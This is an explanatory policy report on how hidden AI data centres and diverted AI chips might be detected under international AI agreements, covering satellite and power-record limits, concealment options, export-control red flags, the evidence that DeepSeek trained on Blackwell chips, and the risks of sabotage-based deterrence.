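An AI data centre that draws more than about 10 MW is probably recognisable in a good satellite image if its owner hasn't disguised it. But an analyst first has to know where to look, and the owner can disguise the site. Researchers can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

### Recognising a data centre in an image

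The 10 MW figure comes from *Data Center Classifier*, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres by their appearance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The sample therefore had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites it contained. If there were 20, the program could have found them all and still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. They also give no figure for false alarms, which matters because a program that called every big building a data centre would get a perfect score on the large sites.

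Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study shows only that the program could recognise a large data centre in an image that someone had already selected, which is much easier than finding one.

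### Searching a whole country

FAS considers satellite images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Large buildings often look alike, and little changes outside a data centre once it is finished. FAS describes automated detection as mainly conceptual for now, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program is a step towards automated detection, but nobody has reported using it to search a country.

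Cost alone wouldn't stop a government from searching a whole country by satellite. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the commercial range, one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. A cheaper search could start with free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharper ones only where a large new roof had appeared. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, which would cover only about 20 Sentinel-2 pixels. Analysts would also have to check the results. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

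Searches work better when other information narrows the area. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre the researchers had already identified in Indiana. In Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre. The companies were building openly in both Mississippi and Ohio.

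### What is missing from Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI's catalogue covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, has mostly covered the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It includes planned sites only after construction has begun. It says many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of capacity. A 30 MW site in an older building could therefore be missing from the catalogue even if a cloud company openly advertises it.

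If the world total is now around 40 million H100e, the uncatalogued 54% comes to more than 20 million H100e. Most of that must belong to known companies, since Epoch AI could attribute over three-quarters of the world's chips to named owners even when it had located only 15% of them.

Even near-complete coverage would not rule out a hidden site. If Epoch AI had catalogued 99% of 40 million H100e, the remaining 400,000 could fill forty sites of 10,000 each.

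### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the outward signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller. They allow roughly 1 kilowatt for each H100e, and rate how well satellites would work with and without deliberate concealment:

| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellites, no concealment | Satellites, active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Effective | Partly effective |
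| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Effective | Ineffective |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ineffective | Ineffective |

Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The most noticeable feature of a data centre with 10,000 H100e would be how much cooling equipment it has for its size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. But the United States has millions of commercial buildings, and well over 100,000 in this size range have a cooling tower, so inspectors would have to use the size of the array to distinguish the data centre from the others.

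A data centre of 1,000 H100e usually uses the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those of an ordinary shop or office. A drone could photograph this equipment more clearly than a satellite, but the images still wouldn't show what it is cooling.

Electricity use is also less distinctive at smaller sites. AI data centres tend to draw a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW, but bitcoin mines and some factories look similar in its records. A steady 100 kW would not stand out among the utility's many business customers.

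These size limits will also shift as chips improve, because the outward signs depend on a site's power use rather than its computing capacity. At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for the last of Google's Omaha buildings, 10 MW would run about 50,000 H100e, five times as many as in Koopmanschap and Barten's table. An inspector who could reliably find every site above 10 MW would still miss more and more computing capacity at smaller sites.

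### Sites hidden on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect this to be difficult at the upper end. They rate satellites, aircraft and power records as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100e and ineffective against one of 10,000. They base these conclusions on reasoning rather than tests, and say the effect of concealment needs more research. The chips that nobody has traced to an owner would be enough for several sites of 100,000 H100e.

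An ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* points out that deliveries and staff would attract little attention there and that construction would leave few signs. A working factory may already have a substation and cooling equipment, so images from before and after the conversion could look much the same. Few factories could add 100 MW without new equipment outside, but many more could add 10 MW.

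A mine or an excavated cavity would hide the building altogether and still let engineers reach the machines. According to the paper, the builders could pass off the work as mining or civil engineering. The heat would still have to leave the ground somewhere. Sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, but only close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The paper covers industrial and underground sites only in a short comparison at the end, without the calculations it provides for the seabed, so its ranking of the three is tentative.

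The seabed is the least likely of these hiding places. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 to 200 MW, including its servers and network. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater can remove the heat. But Microsoft's best-known experiment, which sat off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew only 0.24 MW and contained no GPUs. The Chinese company Highlander's offshore facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is only partly underwater.

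Maintenance is the main obstacle. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed over the two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could repair those that did. Large AI training runs need frequent repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Many interruptions need only a restart, but engineers fix some network faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre. A state could install many spares, at great expense.

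Construction would also be easy to notice. The paper assumes 75 to 100 capsules. The closest comparison for making such pressure vessels is building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large cluster would need. Monitors could watch the shipyards and track the ships. The capsules would be much harder to find once they were on the seabed, although repair ships might reveal their location.

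### Many small sites instead of one

A state could also spread the chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, connected so that they can train one model together. Each would need about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes. That is below Clymer's 10 MW line, and his sample had no sites below that line. Scher and Thiergart think a national government could probably hide each data centre, if it had the chips.

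Splitting a training run across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are slower than those inside a building. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Other researchers have shown that training can work with much less communication, though mostly at small scale. Scher and Thiergart expect a government to find the remaining inefficiency acceptable. For instance, if splitting a run over 20 sites made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

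Spreading the chips across several buildings makes each one harder to recognise but does not hide the purchase of 100,000 chips. It also requires more landlords, electricians, guards and network links, any of which could expose part of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing more on the chips, from the factory onwards, than on the buildings. They also argue that because AI accounts for a minority of the data-centre industry, inspecting every medium-sized data centre would mean visiting many that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

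### How small a site would matter?

Whether an undetected site matters depends on what it could do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit on the total number of calculations in a training run. The strictest is 10²⁴, in a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Another proposal has a limit of 10²⁵, and two have 10²⁷. If chips reached 40% of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a hidden site would need this long to exceed each limit:

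| Site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

Satellite images could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷, because exceeding it within a year would take about 40,000 H100e. They would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴, which a single container of chips could exceed in five months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would therefore start at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

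Any limit may also need to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, while chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Together, these would cut the power needed to train an equally capable model to about a fifth each year. A training run that needed a conspicuous 48 MW one year would need 10 MW the next and about 2 MW the year after. Owners of large, declared data centres would benefit from the same improvements and could stay ahead. That would reassure a state worried about losing its lead, but not one worried that a model of a certain ability is dangerous whoever has it.

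### Records, money and people

Information from inside an organisation doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Of the other sources, power records come closest to finding what satellite images can find, but a state can defeat them by generating its own electricity. Outsiders also need the utility's cooperation to get these records, which they are unlikely to receive in a country that is hiding something. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images as independent checks, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill. That is true of a data centre hidden in a warehouse, but one hidden in a steelworks could escape both checks, because a steelworks is expected to use a lot of electricity.

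The larger a data centre is, the harder its cost is to conceal. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion and a 10 MW site about $380 million. Banks and tax authorities could notice payments of that size by a company with no obvious business. A government could hide the same spending in a secret military budget, so financial intelligence is likely to be more useful against companies than against states.

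Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could also reveal a hidden site. If a manufacturer had sold cooling equipment for 50 MW to a customer with no declared data centre, inspectors could ask where it was installed. This works best when the suppliers are in countries that cooperate. A state that made its own cooling equipment and generators could avoid this kind of detection.

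Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and to help check claims that equipment can't, such as claims about an AI project's purpose. The chance that someone talks rises with the number of people who know. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, a site with 200 staff would have a 63% chance of being reported that year, and one with 20 staff less than 10%. Real staff's decisions would not be independent, since a state would choose people it trusted and threaten them all with the same punishment. Two of the eight proposals also include monitoring where AI researchers work, because a secret project needs some of them and their disappearance from public jobs could be a clue.

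Intercepted communications may reveal little about a hidden data centre. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the centre's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator could eliminate the weak external signs by disconnecting the site from the internet. Disconnecting would be harder for a run spread over 20 sites, because the sites would need links to each other.

Inspections can confirm or rule out what other methods only suggest, but inspectors need to know the site's location. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with a well-hidden site that has strict security. They also suggest checks to ensure that declared data centres are not built with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A declared site is an attractive place to hide chips because its power use, cooling and deliveries already have an explanation.

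### A reactor that satellites had photographed

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. In April 2008, American intelligence officials said that Syria had begun building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001, with North Korean help. Satellites had photographed the building, but extra walls and a false roof hid its shape. It had no cooling tower because buried pipes were to supply river water for cooling. In 2007, photographs taken on the ground, including some of the inside, convinced the Americans that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

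The reactor was probably designed to produce at least 25 MW of heat, about as much as 20,000 H100s with their servers. It never ran, so there was no heat to detect. A state hid the purpose of a building of roughly the size that worries AI researchers, and human sources revealed that purpose when images had not. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such concealment works.

A hidden data centre is harder to deal with than a hidden reactor for two reasons. First, American intelligence needed about six years from the start of construction to identify the reactor at Al Kibar, whereas a data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months to build and could finish a training run a few months later. Second, nuclear material leaves traces. Inspectors who visited Al Kibar in 2008 found particles of processed uranium even though Syria had cleared the site. If an owner removed the chips from a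 data centre, inspectors would find an empty hall with a lot of cooling equipment, and the chips could be running somewhere else.

### How proposed agreements combine the methods

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely more on controlling known chips than on searching for unknown sites:

| Method | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspectors at monitored sites | 7 |
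| Challenge inspections | 6 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Aerial images | 5 |
| Power monitoring | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 |

Two of the eight proposals include none of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden sites. Agreement among the other six is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proposals draw on one another and two of them share a lead author.

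In a typical scheme, states would first declare their chips and data centres. Inspectors would check these declarations and track new chips from the factory to monitored sites. They would also use satellite images, power records and tips to identify places to visit. A state could demand access to a suspected site in another state, which is called a challenge inspection, to find out what was there. If inspectors could track new chips reliably, a state could hide only the chips it already had when the agreement began. Those chips would wear out and fall behind newer ones, although better algorithms would let each remaining chip do more.

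*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares this to layers of Swiss cheese, in which one layer covers the holes in another. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have an 87.5% chance. The combined chance would be lower if the same features hid a site from several methods at once. For example, a site in a military base with its own power station would be out of reach of utility records, commercial auditors and most potential whistleblowers, and the host government would have a plausible reason to refuse an inspection. The paper also warns that governments may regard inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

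Monitoring may be useful even if it misses some sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state which cheats on an agreement still wants to avoid being caught, so it is deterred by the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if exposed. If cheating were worth $10 billion to a state and exposure would lose it $50 billion, a detection rate of just over 20% would make the expected loss greater than the gain. A state that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage would value cheating far more, and even a 90% chance of discovery might not stop it. The penalty for exposure is also uncertain, because it depends on how other states would respond, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse.

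## How well can warning signs be told apart from ordinary business?

Suppose that 1,000 companies buy AI chips and 10 of them divert some. An exporter has a test that catches 80% of diverters and wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers. The test would flag 8 of the 10 diverters and about 50 of the 990 honest buyers, so only about 14% of the flagged companies would be diverters.

This figure depends heavily on the base rate. The same test gives very different results if diverters are rarer or more common:

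| Diverters among 1,000 buyers | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Nobody knows the real base rate of smuggling among chip buyers, and the number of prosecutions doesn't reveal it. An exporter can still get a higher base rate among the buyers it tests by choosing a riskier group, such as new cloud companies in countries that smugglers are known to use.

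### Adding a second test

In the example, the test is 16 times as likely to flag a diverter as an honest buyer (80% divided by 5%). This number, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a buyer is a diverter. Those odds were 1 to 99 before the test, so a flag raises them to 16 to 99, which is the 14% probability given above.

A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 99, which is a probability of 72%. If a company must fail both tests to be flagged, they flag 6.4 of the 10 diverters and only 2.5 honest buyers, but miss 3.6 diverters, compared with 2 for a single test.

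The improvement depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same customs database, a clerk's error could make an honest company fail both. If half of the honest companies that fail the first test also fail the second, about 25 would fail both, and only 21% of the companies flagged by both tests would be flagged correctly. If the second test just repeats the first, the figure stays at 14%.

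Public reports about chips often draw on the same underlying data. Press reports of Malaysia's import surge relied heavily on one X user's figures, and All Eyes on Wagner and C4ADS may have found ELB International in the same trade records. A customs record and a count of the servers in a building are usually wrong for different reasons, so together they are much stronger evidence than two reports that share a source.

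### Ordinary reasons for suspicious patterns

Companies hide many things for commercial reasons. A landowner who learns that Google wants their land will ask for more money, so builders often work through obscure subsidiaries and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. The permit documents for Google's Omaha site, for example, name Westwood Solutions instead.

A large stock of restricted chips can predate the restriction. Babel's *Reuters* mentions that Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, built up a store of Nvidia A100s, which the United States has since banned from export to China. Finding those chips today would not show that anyone had smuggled them. Buyers also rush to take delivery when they expect a rule to change, which may explain part of the surge in Malaysia.

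Regional purchasing offices can make a small country look like an enormous customer, as Singapore did in Nvidia's accounts.

Resale is also a normal part of the trade. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that exporters ask customers what they will do with the chips, and the suggested answers include keeping them in stock, reselling them to a named customer and renting out their computing capacity. The buyer and the user are often different companies, even in well-publicised projects. At Abilene, for example, Oracle reportedly planned to buy the chips for a site that OpenAI also uses.

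Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres in their electricity use and heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, almost the IT power of one of Google's buildings at Omaha.

Construction delays are weak evidence of wrongdoing because they are so common. Khazna's early announcement at Ajman is one example, and satellite analysis reported in April 2026 suggested that nearly 40% of the US data-centre projects due that year might be late. If 40% of honest projects finish late, dishonest projects can be late at most 2.5 times as often, even if all of them are late. A delay would then raise a 1% suspicion of dishonesty to no more than 2.5%.

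### How many sites look alike?

The number of innocent sites that resemble a hidden data centre rises steeply as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten collected these estimates:

| Comparison group | Number of sites | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW, worldwide | 335 to 1,325 | 2023 |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW, worldwide | 10,000 to 30,000 | 2023 |
| Cryptocurrency mines, United States | 137 | 2024 |

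The worldwide figures come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who were only 70% confident in their range for sites above 10 MW. They thought it was probably an undercount, because they were missing Chinese facilities and many data centres that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown a lot since 2023. Pilz and Heim made no estimate for sites above 1 MW, but the number must fall between the counts for the other two sizes.

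These figures leave out other users with a steady demand for power. Above 10 MW, these include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that millions of American businesses are comparable at 0.1 MW.

If inspectors applied the illustrative test to 1,000 sites above 10 MW, they would wrongly flag about 50. Visiting 50 sites would be slow but possible. If they applied it to 20,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, they would wrongly flag about 1,000, not counting other buildings they would have to check, such as supermarkets and telephone exchanges. A test that works for finding large sites can therefore be useless for finding small ones, even if its error rates stay the same. In practice the error rates would be worse, because small data centres are harder to recognise.

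### BIS's red flags

On 13 May 2025, BIS published 11 red flags for companies that sell advanced AI chips. A red flag isn't proof of wrongdoing, but an exporter who sees one is expected to ask questions, and BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. BIS has not published how often honest and dishonest buyers match each flag, so the ratings in this table are judgements:

| Red flag | Honest firms that match it | Does it discriminate? |
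|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Most AI companies founded since then | Poorly |
| 2. The customer received some before October 2022 and many more afterwards | Every hyperscaler | Poorly |
| 3. The customer has only a residential address but orders more than one person could use | Very few | Well |
| 4. The company has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from other versions | Subsidiaries created for one building | Moderately |
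| 5. The installation address is unknown, or the customer won't say where its parent company is based | Few, because they can tell the seller in confidence | Well |
| 6. The named recipient is in an unlikely business, such as a mail centre or a shop that doesn't sell electronics | Few, except where a freight company is listed by mistake | Well |
| 7. The customer shares an address with a blacklisted party, or has a similar one | Tenants of the same office tower | Moderately |
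| 8. The end user's address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | Newly registered subsidiaries | Moderately |
| 9. The purchaser is in a country that requires a licence | Every lawful buyer there | Poorly |
| 10. The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips | Some sites still under construction | Well |
| 11. A cloud company can't confirm that none of its users have Chinese headquarters | Asian cloud companies with lawful Chinese customers | Well for remote access, poorly for smuggling |

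Flag 1 covers companies that started buying after October 2022, and flag 2 covers those that bought much more from then on, so together they cover nearly every growing customer. xAI and Megaspeed, a company linked to an alleged smuggling network, were both founded in 2023 and would both match flag 1, as would hundreds of honest start-ups.

Flag 10 is probably the most useful because a site's power supply physically limits how many chips it can run. At about 2.1 kW of IT power per B200, a buyer of 10,000 needs about 21 MW. If its lease provides 5 MW, it can run only about 2,400. Prosecutors made the same argument about the front company in the Supermicro case.

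An example with invented percentages shows how much this difference matters. If 90% of diverters and 60% of honest buyers match flag 1, a match would raise the probability that a buyer is a diverter from 1% to 1.5%. If 50% of diverters but only 1% of honest buyers match flag 10, a match would raise that probability from 1% to 34%. Flag 10 would be far more useful, even though it misses half the diverters.

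Flag 10 can fail if the written statement that BIS recommends getting from the data centre is false. The Supermicro defendants allegedly produced false leases for data-centre space. BIS also calls site visits or independent auditors good practice, and an exporter could ask the electricity supplier to confirm the data centre's connection. The guidance recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 MW or more, which focuses effort on the largest quantities of chips, but a smuggler could divide an order between several smaller addresses.

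Counting how many flags a buyer matches can be misleading. A new subsidiary may have no purchase history, a minimal website and a lawyer's office as its address, so it would match flags 1, 4 and 8. All three matches follow from the company being new, so an exporter would be wrong to treat them as independent warnings.

Smugglers can also read the list of flags and work around some of them. A website costs very little, and a front company can rent a real office. The physical requirements in flag 10 are harder to fake, so that flag should stay useful longer than most of the others if exporters check it for themselves.

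### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released a model that competed with leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but he published no evidence. Nvidia said DeepSeek's computing complied with export controls. DeepSeek had disclosed that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China before the rules tightened in October 2023.

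The disclosure doesn't contradict the larger figure, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one training run.

A more specific claim followed in February 2026. In *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond, Nvidia declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances.

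In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented technical evidence. Its author, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined Chinese models' published weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software fills a model with random weights, which depend on a starting number, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work between its processor cores. Training changes most of these weights but leaves a few nearly untouched. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work to find which ones reproduced those few weights.

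NDTV Profit's *The Mystery Of 445 Rows* reports that 445 rows of numbers in DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, released in April 2026, could be reproduced exactly on a Blackwell B300, but none could be on an H100. The larger V4-Pro matched another type of Blackwell chip, with 152 processor cores instead of 148. V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, consistent with what DeepSeek had disclosed.

The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. With so many combinations, Unemployment Labs expected the strongest match arising by chance to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models it linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But by mid-November DePue hadn't released his code or logs, so outsiders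 could not repeat the whole search.

The method can't test Wang's claim, because H100s, H200s and H800s leave the same fingerprint. It also doesn't count chips. Based on the size of V4-Pro and its training data, Unemployment Labs separately estimates that the final training run used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. The central estimate is equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, about a tenth of the stock Wang described. DeepSeek may own more, or it may have rented them all and own none.

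Renting is a serious possibility. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that renting such chips abroad was not in itself illegal at the time, though a run on 2,000 Blackwells would use more than six times the capacity that can now require a licence. Some Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials worried that a gap in the rules had allowed such purchases and issued guidance to close it.

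The official's statement and the fingerprint seem to rest on different evidence, so together they make it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells. Only the official has said that the chips are in Inner Mongolia. The fingerprint leaves slight doubt, because a developer could generate the first random numbers on a rented Blackwell and train the model on other chips, though there is no obvious reason to do so.

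The US government has not acted on its own claim about DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek was still not on the list in late November, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 banned chips remains unproven.

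### What happened to earlier signals

Eleven well-known signals show how differently such cases can end. The position is that of early December 2026:

| Signal | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies in Huawei's processors | Confirmed | A teardown of the chip |
| Hao Global's exports | Confirmed | The owner's guilty plea |
| Supermicro's fast-growing customer | Partly confirmed | One guilty plea, though the number of diverted servers is unproven |
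| 35 turbines at Colossus | Partly confirmed | An aerial photograph, which doesn't settle the legal question |
| Blackwells in DeepSeek's training | Partly confirmed | A fingerprint in the weights, which doesn't show location or legality |
| Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue | Mostly explained | Shipment figures |
| Khazna's early announcement at Ajman | Probably explained | Images of normal construction and a later official completion date |
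| An unfamiliar company at Omaha | Explained | Records that connect the site to Google |
| Malaysia's import surge in 2025 | Unresolved | Import values, without a public count of installed chips |
| Megaspeed's missing GPUs | Unresolved | Import records and Nvidia's catalogue |
| Plans for 115,000 chips in Xinjiang | Unresolved | Planning documents, without proof that the chips arrived |

Investigators resolved the clearest cases with evidence beyond the original signal, such as the chips themselves, a defendant's testimony or shipping data. Further analysis of the same statistics has been less decisive. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). That finding makes large-scale smuggling more plausible, but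 only a count of the chips in Malaysian data centres could show how many had left.

The table can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Journalists and prosecutors publicise the most dramatic cases, while an exporter who clears up a suspicious order with one phone call has no reason to tell anyone. Innocent explanations are therefore probably much more common among all signals than among those in the table.

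### The costs of acting too soon or too late

*Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS blacklisted Megaspeed because of a risk, and that the BIS rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it now need a licence for everything covered by US export regulations, which BIS will normally refuse. This could come close to putting a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips out of business.

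If BIS blacklisted every company flagged in the illustrative example, it would punish about 50 honest buyers to stop 8 diverters. Some of their customers might turn to Chinese chips, and other governments would have more reason to resist American controls. Companies might also be less willing to answer questions if honest answers could get them blacklisted.

Waiting also has risks, because chips keep moving. Megaspeed went on importing them for months after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list. That delay was harmful if the company was diverting chips, but otherwise its customers received equipment they were entitled to use.

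It makes sense for an agency to penalise a company if the probability of guilt times the harm of waiting is greater than the probability of innocence times the harm of a wrongful penalty. If the probability of guilt is 14%, waiting would have to do more than six times as much harm as a wrongful penalty. At 72%, acting would be justified even if a wrongful penalty did twice as much harm as waiting.

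While the evidence is weak, low-burden and reversible measures make more sense. An exporter can delay a shipment and ask for an electricity contract, and BIS can request records or inspect a site. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a law that would have given the Commerce Department 30 days to decide whether to blacklist Megaspeed and imposed temporary restrictions in the meantime, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A month's delay would hurt an honest cloud company much less than a blacklisting, though repeated delays could drive away its customers.

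Political considerations can outweigh this calculation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not listing Megaspeed earlier, while President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. BIS listed Megaspeed only after a scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to the company, so the timing is poor evidence that investigators had just found something new.

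Even then, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop sales of foreign-made chips, because BIS had left out a footnote it often includes for that purpose. BIS rejected his reading and said existing rules cover all advanced AI chips.

### Attacking a rival's data centre

Governments might one day use similar evidence to decide whether to attack. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain decisive superiority in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. States that expect sabotage should be less likely to try.

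Unlike a treaty, the proposal needs no inspectors and no agreement between hostile governments. The largest data centres are hard to protect because their locations are known and their cooling equipment and substations are outside. A long training run gives a rival months to interfere. A state that feared sabotage might even invite inspectors to show that it wasn't doing anything dangerous.

An attacker would have to know what the chips were doing, and satellite images and power records can't show that. The same data hall could be training a dangerous model or running a bank's software. At 72% confidence that a site is dangerous, more than one attack in four would hit an innocent site. The people harmed could include foreign customers of the data centre and anyone who relied on the same power station.

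Deterrence also works only if restraint is safer than cheating. Suppose a state's rival attacks whenever a test flags cheating, and the test catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest states. The state can then cut its risk of attack from 80% to 5% by behaving well. If the rival instead attacks every very large data centre, good behaviour brings no protection, and the state would have a strong reason to spread its chips among small or underground sites, which would make later monitoring much harder.

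Covert sabotage would be less dangerous than bombing, but its target could misread it. Large training runs often fail on their own, as Meta found with Llama 3, so a state might mistake sabotage for a faulty cable and not be deterred. It might also blame a real fault on sabotage and retaliate. A physical strike would be unmistakable, but it might fail if engineers had stored copies of the model elsewhere, and it could start a war between nuclear powers.

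Past strikes show how much the quality of evidence matters. Israel bombed Al Kibar only after photographs from inside the building had shown that it was a nuclear reactor. In August 1998, by contrast, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, relying heavily on a soil sample that officials said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The US government never published convincing proof that the factory had made chemical weapons.

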